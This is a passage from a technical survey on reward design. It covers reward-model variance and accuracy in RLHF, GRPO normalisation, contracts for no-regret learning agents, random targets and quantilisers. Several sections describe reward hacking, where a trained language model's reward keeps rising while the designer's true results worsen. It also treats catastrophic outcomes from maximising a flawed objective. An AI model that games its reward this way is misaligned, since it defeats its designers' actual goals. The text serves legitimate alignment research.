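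Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia itself. The researchers made the sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left almost nothing to learn from on those prompts. They then put all the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
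|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first two epochs, which together covered each prompt once, training on a learned reward model beat training on the true reward. A developer who could train for only one pass would therefore have done better with an imperfect copy of the designer's utility than with the utility itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could sometimes fall.

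After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from only six reward models, and the artificial one greatly lowers the correlation for accuracy. In three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlations were 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 for variance alone, and 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 for variance and accuracy combined. Variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training more reliably, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. The theory would suggest this, since a rise in a reward model's score helps the designer only if the score is accurate enough.

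### Different reward models for different language models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues paired six starting models with four public reward models. The starting models came from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families and had about 1 to 3 billion parameters, while the reward models had up to 8 billion. The table gives the gain in true reward after two epochs. The numbers in the headings are the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

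| Starting model | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

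The best reward model varied across the six rows, as the theory predicts, although some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The benchmark was also a fairly good guide, since its top scorer came first in four rows. RM-Gemma's results show that variance cannot replace accuracy. It had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score each time, yet it gave the smallest gain in true reward in four rows and never the largest.

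### Choosing answers without training

Accuracy matters more when developers use the reward model to pick answers. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model generates $N$ answers, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the final answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found the same contrast in practice. They scored 113 reward models on a harder benchmark and used each one to choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven tests. Benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 did similarly well.

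The origin of the reward model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

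### Fast at first, wrong in the end

Another reward model scores the three answers 0.9 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C. Under the first language model, its variance is 0.904 and the true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.233, both the same as for the strict model to three decimal places. But the policy that maximises this reward always answers C, the worst answer. Early training hardly changes how often the language model answers C, because it seldom gives that answer to begin with. A designer who stops early therefore gets nearly all the benefit of the strict model, but training for long enough may lead the language model to answer C.

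In *reward hacking*, the reward keeps rising while the designer's results get worse. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, this tended to happen with reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on those of the model being trained. Training with accurate reward models also moved the language model less far from its starting point for a given level of true reward.

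Benchmark scores and best-of-N results don't always show which reward models will fail in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that served as judges and had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one trained model kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed about equally well at choosing answers in best-of-N tests, but two of them soon led to reward hacking when used for training.

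A designer therefore needs a reward model with enough variance for the language model to make progress within the training budget, and enough accuracy to remain useful until training stops. Accuracy matters more in longer runs. The KL penalty helps by keeping the language model near answers on which people have checked the reward model, but it also slows learning.

### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training. Errors are harmful if they draw the policy towards bad answers. They are usually harmless if they affect answers the starting model almost never gives, or if they score an answer below that model's average. They can be beneficial if they score a mediocre answer low.

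The weaker language model from the example shows how an error in the reward model can help. Its average true reward is −0.49, so answer B, worth 0, is better than its average, and B is 49 times as likely as A. Training on the true reward therefore raises B's parameter 16 times as fast as A's at first. The model could settle on B and then take a very long time to switch to A, the better answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long. The strict reward model scores B too low, so training on it raises A's parameter slightly faster than B's.

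Designers often give partial credit in tasks such as mathematics. Shang and colleagues found that this can slow training if the starting model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also devised accuracy measures that count only harmful errors. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy simpler than a neural network.

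### Why not multiply the rewards?

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but real training estimates the gradient from samples, and the scaling also magnifies the errors in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried scaling the scores in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad answers, or combining several reward models so that a low variance in one matters less.

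GRPO, a popular training method, rescales scores automatically. It draws a group of answers to each prompt and divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only A and B, the lenient model's gap of 0.1 counts for as much as the strict model's gap of 1.9.

Whether this helps depends on whether the small gap reflects a real difference in quality. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning, and reports the clearest gains midway through training on mathematics problems. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division makes the gradient estimate noisier as the variance falls. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward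 came from a noisy learned model, and made little difference when the reward had no noise.

Common reward models for image generators give nearly the same score to every picture made from one prompt. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), normalising these scores then directs most of the training at tiny, spurious differences, so scores rise while the pictures get worse.

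Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged and choose prompts on which its scores already vary. *MMR1* (2025) proves that a prompt's expected contribution to learning is at least proportional to its reward variance. Choosing prompts this way does not correct a reward model that ranks the answers wrongly.

### Reward models that follow the language model

The best reward for a language model can change as it learns. The lenient reward model gives the weaker model its fastest start, mostly by replacing C with B. Suppose the model later answers A 2% of the time, B 97% and C 1%. The strict reward model would then raise A's parameter about 16 times as fast as the lenient one.

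Some systems update the reward during training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which scores answers against written criteria and revises the criteria as the model improves so that they still separate good answers from bad ones. Outside language models, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which an expert adapts rewards to a learner's current policy.

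A reward model's accuracy can also decline as the policy changes, because the model is trained on one set of answers and then used to score others. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more data of the same kind cannot fix this. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences on all answers, training it on the starting policy's answers may give a poor fit to later ones, so RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

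*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the language model's internal activity into the reward model, and reports less reward hacking with little extra overhead. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns from the language model's new answers. It uses its own scores to sort them into good and bad, and leaves out unclear cases. This can sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes, but it adds no new human judgements, so it offers no direct way to correct a confident mistake.

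*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats RLHF as a two-level problem. The upper level fits the reward to people's comparisons, and the lower level trains a policy on that reward. People compare behaviour that the policy produces, so changing the reward also changes the data used to judge it. Ordinary RLHF leaves this effect out of the gradient. Chakraborty and colleagues include it by using the implicit formula for differentiating through a learner, and report needing up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks.

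Their formulation assumes that the lower level reaches a single optimal policy, so it ignores how quickly the language model learns from each reward model. The nested calculation is also computationally demanding for large models. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a less demanding method, SAIL, which replaces the two levels with a single approximate objective. SAIL performed well in experiments, but its original version had no proof of convergence.

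## Paying an agent that learns by trial and error

To choose a reward by search or by gradient, a designer has to run the agent's algorithm or know how it works. A firm that hires another company's software may be able to do neither. The firm may know only that the software learns from experience and does reasonably well over time. That can be enough to predict how much the firm will earn under a payment rule.

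### The contract problem

A *contract* sets a payment for each possible outcome. The designer sees the outcome but not the agent's action, and the agent bears the cost of what it does. Suppose action $a$ costs the agent $c_a$ and leads with probability $p_{ai}$ to outcome $i$, which is worth $r_i$ to the designer. If contract $x$ pays $x_i$ for outcome $i$, the designer and the agent expect to earn

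$$u(x,a) = \sum_i p_{ai}\,(r_i - x_i), \qquad v(x,a) = \sum_i p_{ai}\,x_i - c_a.$$

Payments in this setting cannot be negative. They also come out of the designer's earnings, so even a perfect maximiser should not have the designer's own utility as its objective. If the designer paid the full value of every outcome, the agent would work as hard as was worthwhile, but the designer would earn nothing.

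The benchmark is $U^*$, the most the designer can earn per round from an agent that always picks its best action under the contract and breaks ties in the designer's favour. Economists call this the *Stackelberg value*.

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Agent's action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
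|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

With only two outcomes, the designer's only choice is what share of a success to pay the agent. The agent is willing to make moderate effort once its share reaches 1/3, and full effort once it reaches 2/3. The designer earns $(1 - 1/3) \times 1/2 = 1/3$ in the first case and $(1 - 2/3) \times 1 = 1/3$ in the second, so $U^* = 1/3$.

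### Regret and swap regret

Now suppose the two sides deal with each other for $T$ rounds, and the designer can change the contract. In round $t$ the contract is $x^t$ and the agent takes action $a^t$. Over these rounds, the agent's regret against the best fixed action is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[v(x^t, b) - v(x^t, a^t)\big].$$

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever contracts the designer offers. One example is exponential weights, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total past payoff. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds this algorithm's expected regret by $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ per round, for $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02.

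Exponential weights is also *mean-based*, meaning it rarely picks an action whose record is clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_b^t$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned before round $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever $\sigma_b^t < \sigma_c^t - \gamma T$ for some action $c$, it picks $b$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

*Swap regret* is a stricter test. It lets a critic choose a separate replacement $d(a)$ for each action $a$:

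$$\mathrm{SReg}(T) = \max_d \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[v(x^t, d(a^t)) - v(x^t, a^t)\big].$$

For example, an agent may have been right to work hard when it did, but would have earned more if it had rested each time it chose moderate effort. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm keeps this total small relative to $T$. It also keeps ordinary regret small, because the critic's options include replacing every action with the same one. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

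### Paying first and then stopping

Guruganesh and colleagues asked how a designer should change the contract over time if the agent is mean-based. Suppose the project in their example runs for 1,200 rounds. The best constant contract earns the designer 400. Instead, the designer offers slightly more than 2/3 of each success for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the last 600.

During the first half, the agent makes a full effort, earning about 100 for itself and about 200 for the designer. A moderate effort would have earned the agent almost as much, so the two actions have nearly equal records when the payments stop.

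| Total each action would have earned the agent | Rest | Moderate effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 600 rounds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 900 rounds | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| After 1,200 rounds | 0 | 0 | −200 |

Without pay, a full effort loses 1/2 per round and soon falls behind. A moderate effort loses only 1/6 per round, so it stays ahead of resting until the last round. The agent therefore keeps making a moderate effort, unpaid, throughout the second half. Half of its attempts succeed, which earns the designer another 300. The designer's total of 500 is a quarter more than the best constant contract could earn.

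The agent ends with nothing because it loses in the second half what it gained in the first. Its regret is still about zero, because no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 100, because it would have earned 100 more by resting whenever it made a moderate effort. A no-swap-regret learner would judge moderate effort by the rounds in which it chose that action, and would soon stop choosing it. The designer would then end with little more than the 200 from the first half.

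Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall contract*. They prove that if the designer pays a share of the outcome, some free-fall contract does at least as well against mean-based learners as any other changing contract. The proof starts from the fact that such an agent responds to the average share it has received so far. It then rearranges an arbitrary changing contract without reducing the designer's earnings:

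1. If the agent takes the same action for a while, the designer can replace the shares offered during that time with their average.
2. If two actions are equally good for the agent, a tiny raise makes it choose the more productive one.
3. If the designer is still paying while the agent's effort declines, the designer can pay that money earlier and keep the agent at a more productive action for longer.

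After enough of these changes, all the pay comes at the start. The best free fall begins and ends at average shares that make the agent indifferent between two actions, as 2/3 and 1/3 do in the example, so the designer can find it by trying pairs of such shares.

When the designer can vary the payments for several outcomes independently, other contracts that change over time can earn more than free-fall contracts. In one case with four actions and four outcomes, free-fall contracts earn at most 0.753 per round, while another changing contract earns at least 0.764. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the best contract in general. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) reports that optimising against learners in general games is computationally intractable.

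### When both sides gain

A mean-based agent earns in total roughly what its best fixed action would have earned under the average contract. The agent therefore benefits from a free fall if its average share over the whole period is higher than its share under the best constant contract. In the example, the average share is 1/3, which leaves the agent with nothing.

Another project shows how both sides can gain. Success is worth 80 and the agent has four actions.

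| Agent's action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Lowest share at which the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Light effort | 1 | 1/8 | 10% |
| Medium effort | 25 | 1/2 | 80% |
| Hard effort | 61 | 1 | 90% |

The best constant contract pays the agent 10%. The agent responds with light effort, which earns the designer 9 per round, or 8,100 over 900 rounds, and earns the agent nothing. Paying 80% or 90% throughout would earn the designer 8 per round.

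The best free fall pays 90% for 800 rounds and nothing for the last 100. The agent works hard for the first 800 rounds, earning 11 per round while the designer earns 8. It then makes a medium effort without pay, losing 25 per round while the designer earns 40. The designer ends with 10,400 and the agent with 6,300. If the designer had stopped paying sooner, the agent would then have dropped to a light effort, which earns the designer less per round, even unpaid, than the average already reached.

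Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such gains can reach a factor of order $n$ for the designer and of order $\log n$ for the agent in a family of problems with $n$ actions. A no-swap-regret learner would earn less in these problems, because the designer could do no better than offer the low-paying constant contract. In auctions, by contrast, Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take the whole surplus of a mean-based buyer.

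The designer also needs to know when the relationship will end. If the first project stops after 600 rounds, the designer has gained nothing by paying 2/3. If it goes on past 1,200, the agent rests until the designer pays enough to raise the average share again. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for any percentage gain over the best constant contract, no changing contract can guarantee that gain if the end date is uncertain enough.

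### What any no-regret learner guarantees

A designer who doesn't know whether the agent is mean-based can still rely on its low regret. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove bounds for contracts and for several related problems. Against a no-regret learner, the designer can earn an average of at least

$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}}\right)$$

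with a contract that never changes. The designer needs an upper limit on the agent's regret but doesn't need to know its algorithm.

In the proof, how often the agent takes each action under the fixed contract defines a mixed response. The agent's regret per round is exactly how far that response falls short of the best one. The designer then has to choose a contract that works well even if the agent responds slightly worse than optimally.

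In the first project, the designer could offer 1/3 plus 0.02. Moderate effort then leaves the agent 0.01 per round better off than resting, so an agent whose regret is at most 0.0003 per round can rest in at most 3% of rounds. The designer gives up 0.01 per round in extra pay and loses about another 0.01 to resting, but still earns about 0.314, compared with a $U^*$ of 0.333. A smaller raise would cost less but allow more resting. The best compromise makes both losses proportional to the square root of the regret, so the designer's loss falls tenfold when regret falls a hundredfold.

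Lin and Chen show that the square root is unavoidable in general. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) similarly finds that a designer whose contract already tolerates some suboptimal behaviour can make it tolerate $\epsilon$ more by giving up at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

### What no swap regret rules out

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the designer's average earnings cannot exceed

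$$U^* + \frac{P}{G}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{SReg}(T)}{T},$$

where $P$ is the largest allowed payment. $G$ measures how strongly the designer can favour each action: for every action, some contract makes it better for the agent than any other by at least $G$. The bound requires $T$ to be large enough that swap regret per round is below $G$. It holds even if the designer knows the agent's algorithm and changes the contract every round.

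To prove this, Lin and Chen sort the rounds by the action the agent took and average the contracts within each group. Payoffs are linear in the payments, so averaging preserves what both sides earned. Low swap regret means that, on average over the groups, the agent's action was nearly its best response to the group's average contract. A small change to each average contract makes the action exactly the best response. The designer can then earn at most $U^*$ by definition, and the changes account for the extra term.

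Ordinary regret isn't enough for this proof because it compares the agent's total payoff with what a single action would have earned if played in every round. In the free fall, the average contract over the rounds of moderate effort is zero, and the agent's best response to that average is to rest.

In the first project, $G$ is 1/12 if payments are at most 1, so a swap regret of 0.0003 per round limits the designer's advantage to 0.0036. The limit can be much weaker in other problems. Hartline gives a game in which the possible gain is the agent's regret divided by an arbitrarily small number, so a learner may need a very long time before the bound protects it much.

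| What the designer knows about the agent | What the designer can earn per round over many rounds |
|---|---|
| It always picks its best action | $U^*$ |
| It has no regret | At least nearly $U^*$ |
| It has no regret and is mean-based | Sometimes much more than $U^*$ |
| It has no swap regret | Nearly $U^*$, and at most slightly more |

A designer can therefore replace the assumption of perfect choice with low regret, a property that many learning algorithms share, and still be guaranteed nearly the usual result. Exploiting the agent takes more specific knowledge, but the gains can be large. In one of Lin and Chen's examples, a sender uses signals to influence a receiver's actions, and $U^*$ is 0. The sender earns about 1/2 per round from a mean-based receiver by reversing what the signals mean halfway through.

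### Small gains and private information

Low regret per round can still add up over a finite period. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study a broad family of learners, including exponential weights, in zero-sum games, where ordinary regret already limits how much an opponent can gain above the game's value. If some of the learner's actions are clearly inferior, the opponent gains while the learner is still discovering this, and gains more when the learner is slow. If the learner is fast, an opponent who keeps alternating between strategies can usually profit from its overreactions. Over $T$ rounds, the learner does best with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which leaves the opponent a total gain of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the gain per round still shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

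Lin and Chen's upper bound also assumes that the agent has no private information. Okumura (2025), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, drops that assumption. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at either 4 or 10, and the platform doesn't know which. The platform first charges 7 to see whether the advertiser's algorithm learns to buy. For the rest of the period, it charges just under 10 if the algorithm learned to buy and just under 4 if it didn't. Buying is the advertiser's best response to the final price, so low swap regret doesn't protect the advertiser. Okumura proves that the platform can take almost all of the surplus this way against any no-regret algorithm.

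His remedy is an algorithm that tests whether the platform's terms are stable. It first explores in a way that does not depend on the advertiser's value. If later terms are inconsistent with a fixed policy, it stops buying for good, so a platform that wants to keep earning has to behave as if its policy were fixed. An agent that plans ahead may also hide its preferences to get better terms later. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who has to learn about such an agent. The designer delays its response to the agent's actions. Because the agent discounts the future, the delay makes the agent behave almost as if it cared only about the present.

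A designer who has to learn the agent's preferences may not find the best contract. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) therefore also considers a weaker goal: finding a strategy that small changes would not noticeably improve.

### Do trained AI systems have low regret?

The regret bounds assume that the agent keeps learning as the contract changes. An AI system whose parameters are fixed after training can adapt only through its memory or the text it receives, so its regret depends on how well training prepared it to adapt in these ways.

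Even an agent that keeps learning may not satisfy the assumption. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies policy gradient, a method also used in RLHF, when an agent chooses $T$ times among actions whose average rewards never change. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best action. If the learning rate is below about $\Delta^2/\log T$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in average reward between the best action and the next best, total regret grows only logarithmically with $T$. But Lattimore constructs a case with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones in which a learning rate above the order of $\Delta^2$ can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. As the agent abandons the bad actions, chance makes it favour one of the good ones, and if that is the worse of the two, it may take a very long time to switch. With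 a gap of 0.1, avoiding this requires a learning rate of around 0.01 or lower, ignoring constants.

The analysis treats learning as continuous. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), a follow-up by Lattimore, extends the positive result, but not the negative one, to ordinary discrete updates. When the agent's best two actions are worth almost the same to it, the agent loses little by choosing the second-best, but the designer may lose a lot. This matters for contracts because the best constant contract often pays just enough to make the agent indifferent between two actions.

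Language models can learn to make such choices well on average and still fail badly in some runs. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on similar tasks. The trained models performed about as well as standard algorithms but were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and never recover. A designer who looks only at average regret could miss these failures.

Developers can also train an agent for low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies a very small version of the architecture behind language models. When the training loss is ordinary regret, one solution is a smoothed form of choosing the action with the best record. Whoever pays the agent can exploit this kind of rule with a free-fall contract. Training on swap regret instead leads to a rule that reduces swap regret, so the choice of loss may affect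 how easily others can exploit the model.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proposes a different assumption for language models that reason before acting. It argues that they can update their beliefs about an opponent and eventually learn to give a best response. The paper tests this in five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Other agents may still be able to steer language models that adapt to experience. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained to influence how others learned in repeated games could do so through interaction alone.

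A designer who doesn't know an agent's algorithm can still check its regret by comparing what it earned with what its other actions would have earned. Hartline describes how economists use this idea in online advertising auctions, where bids often cycle instead of settling. The economists assume that bidders have low regret and use this to infer how much each bidder values an advertisement. In one study by Noti and Syrgkanis, this approach predicted bidders' responses to changed conditions better than standard econometric methods did. But low regret under past contracts does not guarantee low regret under new ones, so a designer who plans to change the contract should also test the agent on changing contracts.

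## Agents that aim for a target or pick from the better options

The planners and learners described so far try to achieve as much of their objective as they can. A designer can also build an agent that doesn't try to, and instead aims only to reach a target or chooses at random among the better actions available. Such an agent responds to an objective differently from a maximiser, so the designer must reconsider which objective to give it.

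### Fixed and random targets

Some firms pay managers a bonus for reaching a target and nothing extra for exceeding it. An agent with this incentive chooses the option with the best chance of meeting the target. Suppose it can choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a gamble with a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 0. If the designer's utility equals the payoff, the gamble is better for the designer because its expected utility is 0.7.

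If the target is 0.5, the sure 0.6 always meets it and the gamble meets it 70% of the time, so the agent takes the sure option, which is worse. If the target is 0.8, the agent takes the gamble, because only the gamble can reach it. But it would still gamble if the chance of winning fell to 50%, or even 1%, when the designer would prefer the sure 0.6.

The designer can fix this by drawing the target at random after the agent has chosen. Let $X$ be the outcome of the agent's choice and $T$ the target. Scale the designer's utility $U$ so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, and assume that it never falls as the outcome rises. $U$ then has the same mathematical form as a cumulative distribution function, so the designer can draw $T$ in such a way that $P(T \le x) = U(x)$. If $T$ is independent of $X$, the chance of meeting the target is

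$$P(T \le X) = E\big[P(T \le X \mid X)\big] = E[U(X)].$$

An agent that maximises its chance of success therefore maximises the designer's expected utility. Abbas and Matheson's *Utility-Probability Duality* traces this interpretation to Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) and Bordley and LiCalzi (2000). In the example, the designer draws the target uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Gamble's chance of winning | Better option | Choice with target 0.5 | Choice with target 0.8 | Choice with random target |
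|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Gamble | Sure 0.6 | Gamble | Gamble (70% against 60%) |
| 50% | Sure 0.6 | Sure 0.6 | Gamble | Sure 0.6 (60% against 50%) |

The agent must not see the target before it chooses. If it did, it would take the sure 0.6 whenever the target was 0.6 or lower and the 70% gamble otherwise. The designer would then average $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.64$, instead of the 0.7 from always taking the gamble.

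The distribution of targets also reflects the designer's attitude to risk. If the designer's utility is the square root of the payoff, low targets are more likely, which favours safe options. The sure 0.6 is then worth about 0.77 and beats the 70% gamble. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that getting such attitudes right is central to aligning agents with their users, but they also describe attitudes that no random target can reproduce. For example, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let $t_1$ and $t_5$ be the probabilities that the target is at most $1 million and at most $5 million, and suppose the target is always above zero. The first preference requires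 $0.11\,t_1 > 0.10\,t_5$, and the second requires the opposite.

### A separate target for each option

Abbas and Matheson propose a target that involves no random draw. They define an option's *aspiration equivalent* as the level $\hat{x}$ that the option exceeds with a probability equal to its expected utility:

$$1 - F(\hat{x}) = E[U(X)],$$

where $F$ is the option's cumulative distribution function. An agent that picks the option most likely to meet its own aspiration equivalent also picks the one with the highest expected utility. Abbas and Matheson recommend such targets for delegation, because a manager who finds a better option for the firm also gets a better chance of a bonus.

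However, each option has its own aspiration equivalent, so a single fixed one is not enough. Suppose option A gives the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and option B gives a random number between 0.58 and 0.68. With linear utility, A is worth 0.667 and B is worth 0.63.

| Target | Chance that A meets it | Chance that B meets it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option's own aspiration equivalent | 66.7% | 63% | A |
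| A's (0.577) for both | 66.7% | 100% | B |
| B's (0.617) for both | 61.9% | 63% | B |

Suppose an agent picks the option with the best chance of meeting a fixed target, and utilities run from 0 to 1. If it has two options with different expected utilities, some target will make it pick the better one. This is because an option's expected utility equals its average chance of meeting a target drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the better option must have the higher chance for at least one target. With three options, there may be no such target. For example, the agent might choose between a sure 0.5, a 45% chance of 1, and a mixed bet that pays 1 with a probability of 40% and 0.5 with a probability of 50%. The mixed bet has the highest expected utility, 0.65, but no target makes the agent pick it. The sure option has the best chance of meeting any target up to 0.5, and the 45% gamble has the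 best chance of meeting any target above that.

Even with a separate target for each option, the method works only under certain conditions. An option's distribution has to be continuous and increasing around its target. A sure 0.6, for example, has no aspiration equivalent, since it meets any target either always or never. The designer and the agent must also agree on the probabilities, and someone has to recalculate the target whenever the forecast changes. Abbas and Matheson raise a manager's target from $3 million to $4.1 million after a better project turns up. A manager who supplies the forecasts could often get an easier target by understating them. Calculating an option's target also requires its expected utility, so whoever sets the targets has already made the comparison the agent was supposed to make.

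### Maximising a flawed objective

Random targets help a designer who can write down the right utility function, while other designs are meant for people who can't. A flawed objective can rank the common options correctly and still lead a maximiser to a rare, bad one, as when the reward model gave its top score to answer C. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example.

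*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which such errors lead to disaster. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed substitute for the designer's true reward. The paper compares it with two agents that know less. One acts in ignorance, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does no harm. The other skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the world to get it. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

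To stay above the threshold, the substitute must contain at least $d/p$ bits of information about the true reward. Here $d$ is how far the threshold is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the substitute has to identify good outcomes for many different circumstances.

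For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, $d$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small file. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how small $p$ is, and the paper estimates $p$ only informally.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. An extension lets the designer generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Neither version covers a designer who keeps correcting the objective while the agent works. According to the paper, most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and designers can typically patch a flaw once they find it.

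An objective based on outcomes can reward an agent for curing cancer even though nobody knows how to do it, and limiting how hard the agent pursues outcomes also limits this benefit. But the paper also proves that, however little information the designer can convey, some substitute reward and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than acting in ignorance, provided that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree.

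### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way of setting that limit, the *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser. The designer supplies an objective $g$, a fraction $q$ and a *base distribution* $\pi_0$, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by $g$ and shortlists them from the top until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then picks one of the shortlisted actions at random, in proportion to those probabilities. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the trusted source.

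The draw divides the base probability of each action in the top group by $q$. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and the remaining actions get nothing. The quantiliser's policy $\pi_q$ therefore satisfies $\pi_q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action. Let $c(a)$ be any harm that the objective leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

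$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

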